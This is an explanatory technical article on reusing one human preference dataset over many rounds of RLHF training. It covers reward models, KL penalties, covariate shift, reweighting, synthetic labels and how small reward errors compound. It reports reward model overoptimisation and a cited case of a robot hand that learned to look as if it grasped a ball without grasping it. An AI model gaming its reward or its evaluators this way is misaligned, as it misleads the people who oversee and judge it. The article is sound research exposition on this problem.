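# Reusing one human preference dataset over many rounds of language model training

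## How one set of human comparisons is reused over many training rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions then replace human judgements while the language model trains. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

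Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a judgement from a strong AI model. Many developers therefore collect human comparisons once and rely on a model's judgements in every later round. This works as long as the model's judgements match those people would have made about answers that no person has read. How long they continue to match, and whether collecting new human comparisons corrects a mismatch, depends partly on what is measured.

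### The pipeline

People take part in the first half of the pipeline. The second half can run without them.

1. Developers take a pretrained language model and train it on example answers. This step is supervised fine-tuning, and its product is the SFT model. It is the starting *policy*, a term for the language model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.
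2. The SFT model generates two or more responses to each prompt.
3. A labeller reads the responses and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a *comparison*.
4. Developers train a *reward model* on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score.
5. The policy generates responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. These scores, or preferences derived from them, are *synthetic labels*.
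6. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable.
7. The adjusted policy generates new responses, and steps 5 and 6 repeat. Each repetition is a *round*. If nobody retrains the reward model in the meantime, it is a *frozen reward model*.

The standard early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. They trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning that followed used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

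In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open version of the loop. They trained one reward model, then ran three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. They paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and trained the policy directly on these synthetic comparisons. They used the reward model in place of people because of cost, and conjectured that this might work because a model that judges answers usually generalises better than one that writes them. The starting data mixed human preferences with preferences from an AI model, which came from the UltraFeedback dataset.

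### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

A labeller supplies a choice, but the training algorithm needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of each choice:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

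Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, and r is the score. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise that to 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more than an expected one.

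Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Developers have to fix a zero point. To set it, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

The human comparisons are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on comparisons from four fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. A reward model that scores 70% against single human labels may therefore be nearly as accurate as the labels allow. It also reflects the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the system with the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with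 human values in some broader sense.

### The KL-penalised objective

If the policy simply maximised the score, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Most pipelines therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The policy trains to maximise

J(π) = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

The average is over prompts x and responses y that the policy generates. The policy gives response y probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it probability π₀(y|x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities.

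If a response is now ten times as probable as under the reference model, its log ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, this lowers its score by 0.23 points.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy's probability for a response is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). At β = 0.1, one additional point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The multiplier is the same whether that point reflects human preferences or an error in the reward model. Practical training stops well short of this solution, but the formula shows that the penalty limits how far the policy moves from π₀ without correcting the reward model's errors.

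The distances can be large. Dong and colleagues cite earlier RLHF training in which the average probability ratio passed e^25, roughly 72 billion. Small changes can produce a ratio this large because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments). In a 250-token response, a 10.5% rise in each token's probability is enough.

### Three meanings of dilution

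People who worry that synthetic data "dilutes" the human signal may have any of three quantities in mind.

The *human share* is the fraction of training examples whose label came directly from a person. With H human comparisons and S synthetic examples per round, the share after n rounds is H / (H + nS). For example, if there are 10,000 human comparisons and each round adds 50,000 synthetic examples, the human share is 16.7% after one round, 3.8% after five, and about 2% after ten.

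The human share is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether the 500,000 synthetic labels are right. It would be 2% whether those labels matched human judgement 95% or 55% of the time. The share also depends on what one counts. In the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT it was zero, since human judgement reached the policy only through the reward model, yet labellers still preferred the result to the SFT model.

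A second meaning is a fall in the frozen reward model's *accuracy* on the policy's current responses, where accuracy is the fraction of fresh response pairs that it ranks as most people would. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why accuracy can fall. The reward model is an imperfect approximation of human judgement, and it was trained to be as good as possible on the SFT model's responses. As the policy changes, its responses stop resembling those, and the best approximation for the old responses is generally not the best one for the new. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes the same shift as a common problem in RLHF.

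The third is a growing gap between the reward model's scores and human judgement when both are put on a common scale. Ackermann and colleagues describe the typical pattern, called *overoptimisation*, in which scores keep rising while the quality people perceive stalls or declines.

These quantities often change together, but they can also change independently. Suppose people reliably prefer code that runs, and the reward model has learned to recognise running code in any style. Ten rounds could then reduce the human share to 2% without changing accuracy. A single long round on 10,000 synthetic examples leaves the human share at 50%, but hard optimisation within that round may make the policy's outputs very different from anything the labellers read.

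The gap can also widen without accuracy falling, because accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders responses, not on the size of the differences between them. Suppose labellers valued each worked example in an answer at one point, and the original answers had at most two examples. The reward model learns to add a point per example. In longer answers, people value each example after the second at only half a point. The reward model still ranks every pair as most people would, so its accuracy is perfect, but it gives an answer with ten examples 10 points when people value it at 6.

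When a policy's responses grow alike, pairs can become near ties, so small scoring errors flip their order and accuracy drops, although the average score may still be about right. This is a realistic worry when measuring accuracy over several rounds, because RLHF tends to reduce the variety of a policy's responses, as Bai, Jones and colleagues noted in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

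Most people care about *anchoring*, the degree to which the policy's behaviour still follows what people would prefer. Accuracy and the gap are evidence about anchoring, but the human share alone is not.

### What counts as a refresh

A *refresh* means collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their procedure could be repeated in this way, though most of their comparisons used responses from supervised models. Bai and colleagues did so routinely, about once a week according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023). Bai and colleagues also showed labellers responses from several versions of the policy at once, partly to offset the loss of variety.

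A developer who collects new comparisons can keep using the old ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes three ways to retrain the reward model, using the newest batch alone, all batches together, or a sample from each. Collecting new comparisons also takes time. Lambert describes a small data contract, worth around $500,000, that delivers weekly batches over six weeks. A policy that keeps training during those weeks will have changed again before the last batch arrives.

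Several other operations resemble a refresh, and relabelling by a model is the easiest to mistake for one. The current policy writes new responses, and a reward model or another AI system judges them, without any new human judgement. The terms "online" and "iterative" RLHF can refer to either practice. Dong and colleagues, for example, call their method online iterative RLHF, but their labels came from a reward model they had trained beforehand.

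Developers can also retrain the reward model on the same human comparisons, without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues do this by giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. This helps little if the original labellers never judged responses like the ones the policy now produces, because the dataset then has few relevant comparisons to give more weight to.

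Restarting the policy at the SFT model undoes the drift, so for a while the policy's responses resemble the ones that people judged. But if the reward model is still the old one, training still relies on the same scores, with the same errors in them. Wolf and colleagues treat the policy's starting point as independent of how the reward model gets its data, and real pipelines combine the two in different ways. Bai and colleagues restarted from the SFT model each time, while Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, which halved their training time.

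The KL penalty also adds no information about human preferences. How well it keeps the policy near the responses people judged depends on the reference model. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference in all three rounds, so the penalty measured total drift from that model. If a developer resets the reference to the latest policy at the start of every round, the penalty measures only that round's change, and small changes over ten rounds can add up to a large one.

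### Why experiments replace people with a gold reward model

Measuring accuracy or the gap directly would require people to judge responses at many points along many training runs. The differences between neighbouring points are small, so each estimate needs many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model, the *gold reward model*, in place of people. They treated its score as the truth within the experiment.

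Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against a small model's score and measured the gold score at every stage. Wolf and colleagues used the same design to study refreshes, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and small models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The gold model is deliberately larger so that the small models can only approximate it, much as any reward model can only approximate human preferences.

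The design gives clean measurements at almost no cost per label, but it leaves out much of what happens with human labels. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model always picked the response with the higher gold score, even when the scores were close, whereas the InstructGPT labellers disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time. Gao and colleagues regard a different omission as the main one. Human labels can diverge from what people actually want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model cannot reproduce that failure, because the experiment treats its scores as the true preferences.

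They also warn that reward models may share errors. When the gold model and the small model make the same error, their scores agree and the experiment does not detect a real loss of quality.

The gold model is also a frozen reward model. In Gao and colleagues' study, it was trained mostly on comparisons of supervised models' responses. Its scores are extrapolations too when responses are far from those, and they cannot be checked within the experiment. Simulated results are therefore most trustworthy at modest distances from the SFT model and least trustworthy at the large distances that many rounds of reuse can produce.

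## Theory: what old comparisons can say about a model that has moved

Mathematical analysis doesn't need a stand-in for human judges. A theorist assumes that people's choices follow a fixed rule, then works out how much can be learned from a set of comparisons about how that rule applies to responses nobody compared. But every result depends on assumptions that are hard to check for a large neural network. The most important is that some setting of the reward model's parameters would reproduce human preferences exactly.

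### When the reward model cannot represent human preferences

Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting would, so the best fit depends on which responses the training data contain.

Suppose that people judge answers only by length, and that an answer of h hundred words is worth 6h − h² points. Its value rises until 300 words and falls after that. The reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The SFT model writes answers of 100 or 200 words, worth 5 and 8 points. With a difference of 3 points, people pick the longer answer 95% of the time, and the reward model correctly learns to add 3 points per hundred words.

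The policy then moves to answers of 400 or 500 words, worth 8 and 5 points. People now pick the shorter answer 95% of the time, while the reward model predicts they will pick the longer one 95% of the time. A line that falls by 3 points per hundred words would fit these answers but not the old ones. A million more comparisons of 100-word and 200-word answers would only confirm the rising line.

The general argument has the same shape. Let L_π(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses that policy π writes. Let θ₀ be the parameters with the lowest loss on the SFT model's pairs, and θ* those with the lowest loss on the current policy's pairs. By definition,

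L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ*)

Ordinary training approaches θ₀ as the number of old comparisons grows, so adding more of them does not remove any difference between the two sides. In the length example, the loss on the new answers is 2.91 with the old line and 0.19 with the best line. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, meaning that the inputs have changed, the rule linking inputs to labels has not, and the model cannot represent that rule.

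The inequality doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be zero. Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the difference. This limit may stay above zero even with unlimited data, but that doesn't prove the difference does. The argument shows why more labels of the old kind may not help, but not how fast the reward model gets worse.

### When it can represent them exactly

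If some setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, that setting is best for both old and new responses, so ordinary training on old data leads to the right model without correcting for the shift. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this analysis to work by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) has a stronger result. For a large set of such problems, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data by more than a constant factor. Maximum likelihood is also how developers usually train reward models. The prediction loss on the new data shrinks in proportion to

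Tr(I_new · I_old⁻¹) / N

where N is the number of old examples. The matrices I_new and I_old measure how precisely each kind of data determines each parameter. The expression is large when the new predictions depend on parameters that the old data barely constrain.

The length example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model can now learn any curve of the form ah + bh². Comparisons between only 100-word and 200-word answers give one difference in points, which isn't enough to determine both a and b. If the data also includes 150-word answers, which are worth 6.75 points, there are two differences, 1.75 and 1.25. These determine the curve, so the reward model correctly predicts that 400 words will beat 500.

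This works only if the estimates are precise. An error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between 100 and 150 words shifts the predicted difference between 400 and 500 words by 1.1. If both estimates are off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the prediction shifts by 2.4, which is 80% of the true difference of 3. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

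In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their error bound depends on how the two responses in each old pair differed. If the paired responses differed in length and tone but never in honesty, no number of these comparisons can determine the weight on honesty. When developers can choose which pairs people judge, the error bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons.

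It isn't clear how close large reward models come to this favourable case. Their ability to represent very complicated functions is a reason to think they come close. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that disagreement among labellers can produce cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry reward model of any size would be misspecified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* noted a lack of systematic studies of misspecified models with very many parameters, which would include such reward models.

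### Reweighting the old comparisons

The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues estimates θ* from the old comparisons alone.

The quantity to minimise is the average loss over pairs from the current policy. Written as a sum over all prompts x and all pairs of responses A and B, it is

L_π(θ) = Σ P(x) · π(A|x) · π(B|x) · ℓ(x, A, B; θ)

where P(x) is the probability of the prompt and ℓ is the expected loss on that pair. The available pairs came from the SFT model, π₀. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(A|x) · π₀(B|x) gives

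L_π(θ) = Σ P(x) · π₀(A|x) · π₀(B|x) · w(x, A, B) · ℓ(x, A, B; θ)

w(x, A, B) = [π(A|x) · π(B|x)] / [π₀(A|x) · π₀(B|x)]

This is an average over old pairs, each weighted by w. If A is now three times as probable as it was under the SFT model and B is half as probable, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The weight depends only on these two ratios because the prompts are the same and people are assumed to judge a given pair the same way whichever model wrote it.

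The method needs the SFT model to have some chance of writing every response the policy writes. Language models technically meet this condition because they assign every sequence of tokens a positive probability. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion is very unlikely to appear among 20,000 comparisons. Developers also need to know the probability that the original model assigned to each response, and they may not have it if they got the comparisons from elsewhere.

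Ackermann and colleagues bound the error that remains. Suppose that no weight exceeds W and that the loss on a single comparison never exceeds C. Let θ̃ be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss on N old comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_π(θ̃) − L_π(θ*) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of this type can fit random labels on N pairs. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, if the parameters stay within a fixed range. With enough old comparisons, the reweighted reward model gets as close as desired to the best one for the current policy, but the number needed grows roughly with the square of the largest weight.

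That number quickly becomes impractical. With 20,000 comparisons, a 5% chance of failure and scores between −2 and 2, the last term of the bound is about 0.077 × W. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693. At W = 9 the last term alone exceeds that loss, so the bound no longer guarantees that the reweighted model is better than one that has learned nothing. W reaches 9 if both responses in a single pair have become three times as probable. Reweighting may still work at that point, since the bound describes a worst case.

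Large weights also make the estimates erratic, so Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments (described in a later section). This turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The bound assumes the full weights, so it cannot explain the results of those experiments.

### How many comparisons remain after reweighting

When a few old pairs have most of the total weight, the rest contribute little. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) defines it as the number of samples from the new distribution that would give about the same precision as N reweighted old ones. A common approximation divides N by the average squared weight.

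The following illustration uses normal distributions in place of language models. Describe each response by one number. The SFT model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the policy's follow one with mean m and the same variance. The KL divergence is then m²/2, and the average squared weight of a single response is e^(m²), or e^(2·KL). The weight of a pair is the product of two independent response weights, so its average square is e^(4·KL). The effective number of pairs is therefore

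N_eff = N · e^(−4·KL)

| KL divergence from the SFT model (nats) | Effective number of pairs, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,406 |
| 0.5 | 2,707 |
| 1 | 366 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1 |

The rate of decline is specific to these distributions. For language models, the KL divergence doesn't determine the average squared weight. Suppose a policy gives 1% probability to a response that had a probability of one in a billion under the SFT model, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the average squared weight of a single response is about 100,000.

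In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this average to measure how well old data cover a policy. Apart from constants, it equals the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. They show that the chi-squared divergence measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's responses will carry over to another policy, and that KL divergence does not.

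Even a correct effective count would not predict the reward model's accuracy. The count uses an old comparison as evidence only about the responses in it, but a reward model can apply what it learns from one response to another. If it has learned from thousands of comparisons that people dislike arithmetic errors, it may recognise an error in a response that the SFT model would almost never have written. A reward model with an effective count of seven may therefore be more accurate than one trained on seven comparisons.

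*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such generalisation. Three responses have two features each, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is 10 times the first feature plus the second, so the responses are worth 10, 5.5 and 1. Labellers compare only the first two. Because all three responses lie on a straight line in feature space, the difference of 4.5 between the first two also determines how far the third falls below them, although nobody judged it.

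They then ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, and drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50 responses. Training raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, 500 responses had no shared features and the comparisons covered half of them. Training raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although the data contained no evidence about the quality of those responses. Real reward models presumably fall between these two cases, and locating them requires measurement.

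### Which methods need the data to cover everything

Song and colleagues also ask what old comparisons must cover before a training method can guarantee a good policy. They compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities imply a score for each response, equal to β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) up to a constant for each prompt.

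They find that DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does. Identity preference optimisation, a related method, also needs global coverage.

Their proof uses a reference model that generates only two of three possible responses. Suppose DPO learns almost perfect scores for those two, but both are slightly too low. The policy's probabilities for them then add up to, say, 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 goes to the third response, which appears in none of the comparisons. Because the reference model never generates that response, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the penalty in the training objective. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite, but it could still be very large.

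RLHF needs only *local coverage*, meaning that the limit on probability ratios has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This works because the policy generates responses during training, so the KL penalty acts on what it actually writes. If scores stay between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. The policy's shortfall compared with the best one is then at most proportional to

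C_KL · √ε

where ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and C_KL is the largest probability ratio that any policy within the KL limit can reach.

But the local region can be large. If scores range from −1 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats. Song and colleagues warn that C_KL can grow exponentially with that limit, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

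They also tested a hybrid method that trains on the old comparisons with DPO but applies the KL penalty to responses from the current policy. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the final KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The additional responses had no labels, so the improvement cannot have come from new information about preferences. Both policies remained usable at distances where the normal-distribution formula would leave no effective comparisons.

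Huang and colleagues weaken the coverage requirement further. Their method changes one line of DPO so that it also penalises the chi-squared divergence. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the new penalty can make a response at most about 11 times as probable as before, ignoring constant factors. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000 times. They prove that, with suitable tuning, their method's policy is competitive with any policy that the old comparisons cover well, even if they cover other policies badly.

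So part of overoptimisation comes from how training uses the comparisons, and a more cautious method could avoid that part without new labels. But the policy may then have to stay closer to the old data. The guarantee also assumes that Bradley–Terry scores describe people's preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have the same guarantee for preferences in general, including those that contain cycles.

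### What synthetic labels can add

A long training run may produce millions of synthetic labels from a few thousand comparisons. Swamy and colleagues argue that these labels contain no new information about human preferences, because processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source (the data-processing inequality).

Let H be what people prefer, D the human comparisons, K everything the pretrained model learned before it saw those comparisons, and S the synthetic labels. Developers train the reward model and the policy on D, starting from K. The synthetic labels therefore depend on H only through D and K, and

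I(H; S | K) ≤ I(H; D | K)

Here I(H; S | K) is the information about H that S adds to K. Ten million synthetic labels cannot contain more of this information than the original comparisons do.

K may be substantial, because pretraining text contains many examples of people praising, correcting and complaining about one another's writing. A reward model may therefore judge some responses well even if no labeller compared anything similar. But this knowledge predates the synthetic labels, and producing more of them does not add to it.

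The inequality in this form applies only to pipelines with no other source of information. A separate AI system that judges the responses may add what it learned from other human data. Testing a computer program shows whether it works, which may be useful even though it isn't a human judgement.

Synthetic labels can still improve a policy, because the policy may not have learned everything that the comparisons could teach it. Swamy and colleagues showed this on a summarisation task. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same human comparisons, both from the same starting model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and they paired the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. One further round of training on these pairs raised the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, without new human data. In a related comparison, policies trained on synthetic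 pairs beat those trained directly on the human comparisons by 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size they tried.

This is puzzling because Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training reach the same policy if both can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum. They tested several explanations for the difference, including that redundant examples make the optimum easier to find, much as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. But nearly tripling the synthetic data by adding prompts barely helped.

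They favour the explanation that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from a limited set of comparisons than a policy can. The synthetic labels would then pass what the reward model has learned to the policy. Consistent with this explanation, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones did.

If the explanation is right, the benefit should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and synthetic labels improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. The second scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. To judge by that standard, a model must in effect know the reference, in which case it could simply write it out. Synthetic labels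 brought no improvement in this second experiment.

The evidence comes from one kind of task, mostly with AI judges, and Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. If that explanation is right, the benefit has a limit. Once the policy reliably writes what the reward model ranks highest, it can learn little more from the reward model, and further increases in score are more likely to come from the reward model's errors. The next section discusses whether those errors accumulate over many rounds.

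New human comparisons can exceed this limit, but only if they concern differences that are still uncertain. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses an algorithm that always asks people to compare two responses from the current policy. In its example, one response is worth 1 point and two others are worth 0. The policy may settle on the two worthless responses, and comparing those two gives no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the maximum score to β. At a ratio of 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

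Always comparing the current policy's responses with the original model's can fail too. If the original model is much worse, people nearly always pick the new response, so their choices reveal little about which new responses are better. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified setting without prompts.

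## Theory: how errors add up when selection is repeated

A small error in a reward model does little damage in a single round, but over many rounds it keeps acting on a policy that it has already changed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a model trains repeatedly on selected samples of its own output. Its motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user several pictures for each prompt. Users' favourites end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. The same mathematics applies if a frozen reward model picks the favourites instead of users.

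### The repeated-selection update

In each round, the current model generates K candidates independently. A selector picks one, and each candidate's chance of being picked is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all K candidates, where r is the reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model then learns to imitate the selected candidates.

Let pₜ(x) be the probability of response x after t rounds. The response can appear in any of the K positions, with probability pₜ(x) in each, and it then has to beat its K − 1 rivals. Adding up the K positions gives

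pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average over rivals of [ K · e^(r(x)) / ( e^(r(x)) + sum of the rivals' e^r ) ]

The factor H(x) grows with the response's reward, and it can never exceed K. When K is very large, the rivals' average e^r settles at its mean under the current model, and the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^(r(x)) / (mean of e^r under pₜ)

Because the denominator is the same for every response, pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)) after t rounds. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one fully optimised run at β = 0.1.

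KL-penalised rounds add up in the same way if developers reset the reference model each round. They don't add up if the SFT model stays the reference, because every round has the same exact solution.

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that it learns the winners' distribution perfectly, and that the reward function never changes. If rewards also have an upper limit that the starting model can reach or approach, the average of e^r rises every round until all remaining responses have practically the same reward. If the starting model gives the top-scoring responses some probability, the loop ends with the starting model restricted to those responses. The "human preferences" in the paper's title are whatever the selector rewards, so when the selector is a frozen reward model, the loop maximises that model's score, even where that score is wrong.

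### A small error over many rounds

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of response, A and B, equally often. People consider them equally good, but a frozen reward model overrates A by 0.2 points. In the limit of many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After 10 rounds the odds have grown by a factor of e^2, about 7.4, and A makes up 88% of responses. After 20 rounds the factor is e^4, about 55, and A makes up 98%.

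Now suppose developers refresh the reward model before every round, and each new reward model has its own independent error, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The error favours A in some rounds and B in others. The sum of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 · √n, which is 0.63 after 10 rounds. The typical shift is a factor of e^0.63, or about 1.9, towards either A or B.

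| Rounds | Odds shift with a frozen reward model | Typical odds shift with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 55 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 22,000 | 4.1 |

Real differences in quality also add up, which is the reason to repeat selection. If people value B at 0.1 points more than A, the true signal adds 0.1 in B's favour each round. A frozen reward model with a random error of standard deviation 0.2 still has a 31% chance of scoring A higher, and more rounds don't lower that chance. If the errors are independent in each round, the signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, while the noise grows only in proportion to √n. The chance that A ends up favoured then falls to about 6% after 10 rounds and 1% after 20.

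These results assume that errors are independent between batches of labels. If every batch of labellers overrates confident answers by 0.2 points, the odds of a confident answer are multiplied by 7.4 after 10 rounds and by 55 after 20, the same as if the labels had never been refreshed. After n rounds, a shared bias b and an independent error of standard deviation s change the logarithm of the odds by n · b on average, with a standard deviation of s · √n. Unless b is zero, the shared bias eventually has a larger effect than the independent error.

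Keeping the old comparisons makes errors less independent across rounds. If each refresh averages the new batch with all earlier ones, later reward models are more accurate, but the first batch's error contributes to all 10 rounds. The typical shift after 10 rounds is 2.3 times, slightly worse than the 1.9 times from using only the newest batch.

Some developers restart from the base model, which removes the shifts that earlier reward models caused but also removes the gains. To regain the strength of ten rounds, they have to optimise the latest reward model ten times as hard, which multiplies its error by ten. If that reward model learned from a single batch, the typical shift is again 7.4. If it learned from all ten batches, their independent errors average out to 0.063, and the shift is again 1.9. So a restart helps when the new reward model is better than the old ones, and pooling comparisons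 is one way to make it better. A restart does not reduce a bias that all ten batches share.

The odds shift more slowly with fewer candidates. With only two, the frozen error shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7 after 10 rounds and 7.7 after 20. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that for any number of candidates K ≥ 2, the lower-scoring of two responses loses at least a fixed fraction of its relative probability per round. Responses favored by a constant error therefore eventually dominate.

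### How much harm a constant error can do

The shift from B to A reduces variety but not quality, because people like both equally. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove a more general version. If the starting model writes some responses whose reward is just below the maximum, an arbitrarily small constant error in the reward can lead to a final set of responses that has none in common with the set reached without the error. For instance, if the best responses have a reward of 5 and another kind has a reward of 4.9, overrating the second kind by 0.2 leaves only that kind.

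The loss of quality in this example is 0.1 points. In general, if no score is off by more than 0.2 points, the responses that survive can be at most 0.4 points worse than the best ones. Repeated selection can therefore turn a tiny error into a completely different policy, but only a large error can cause a large loss of quality. Large errors are more likely for responses unlike those the labellers judged, and repeated selection will favour such a response if the error raises its score and the policy has any chance of writing it.

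Ferbach and colleagues showed in an experiment how an incidental preference can build up. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 using a reward based on a classifier's confidence in each image's class. The reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The class proportions became steadily more unequal over the rounds.

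### Mixing in original data

A common remedy is to include original data in every round. If α is its share of the training data and p_ref its distribution, the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · H(x)

No response's probability can then fall below α times its original value. In Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, when two thirds of the images were real, the class proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

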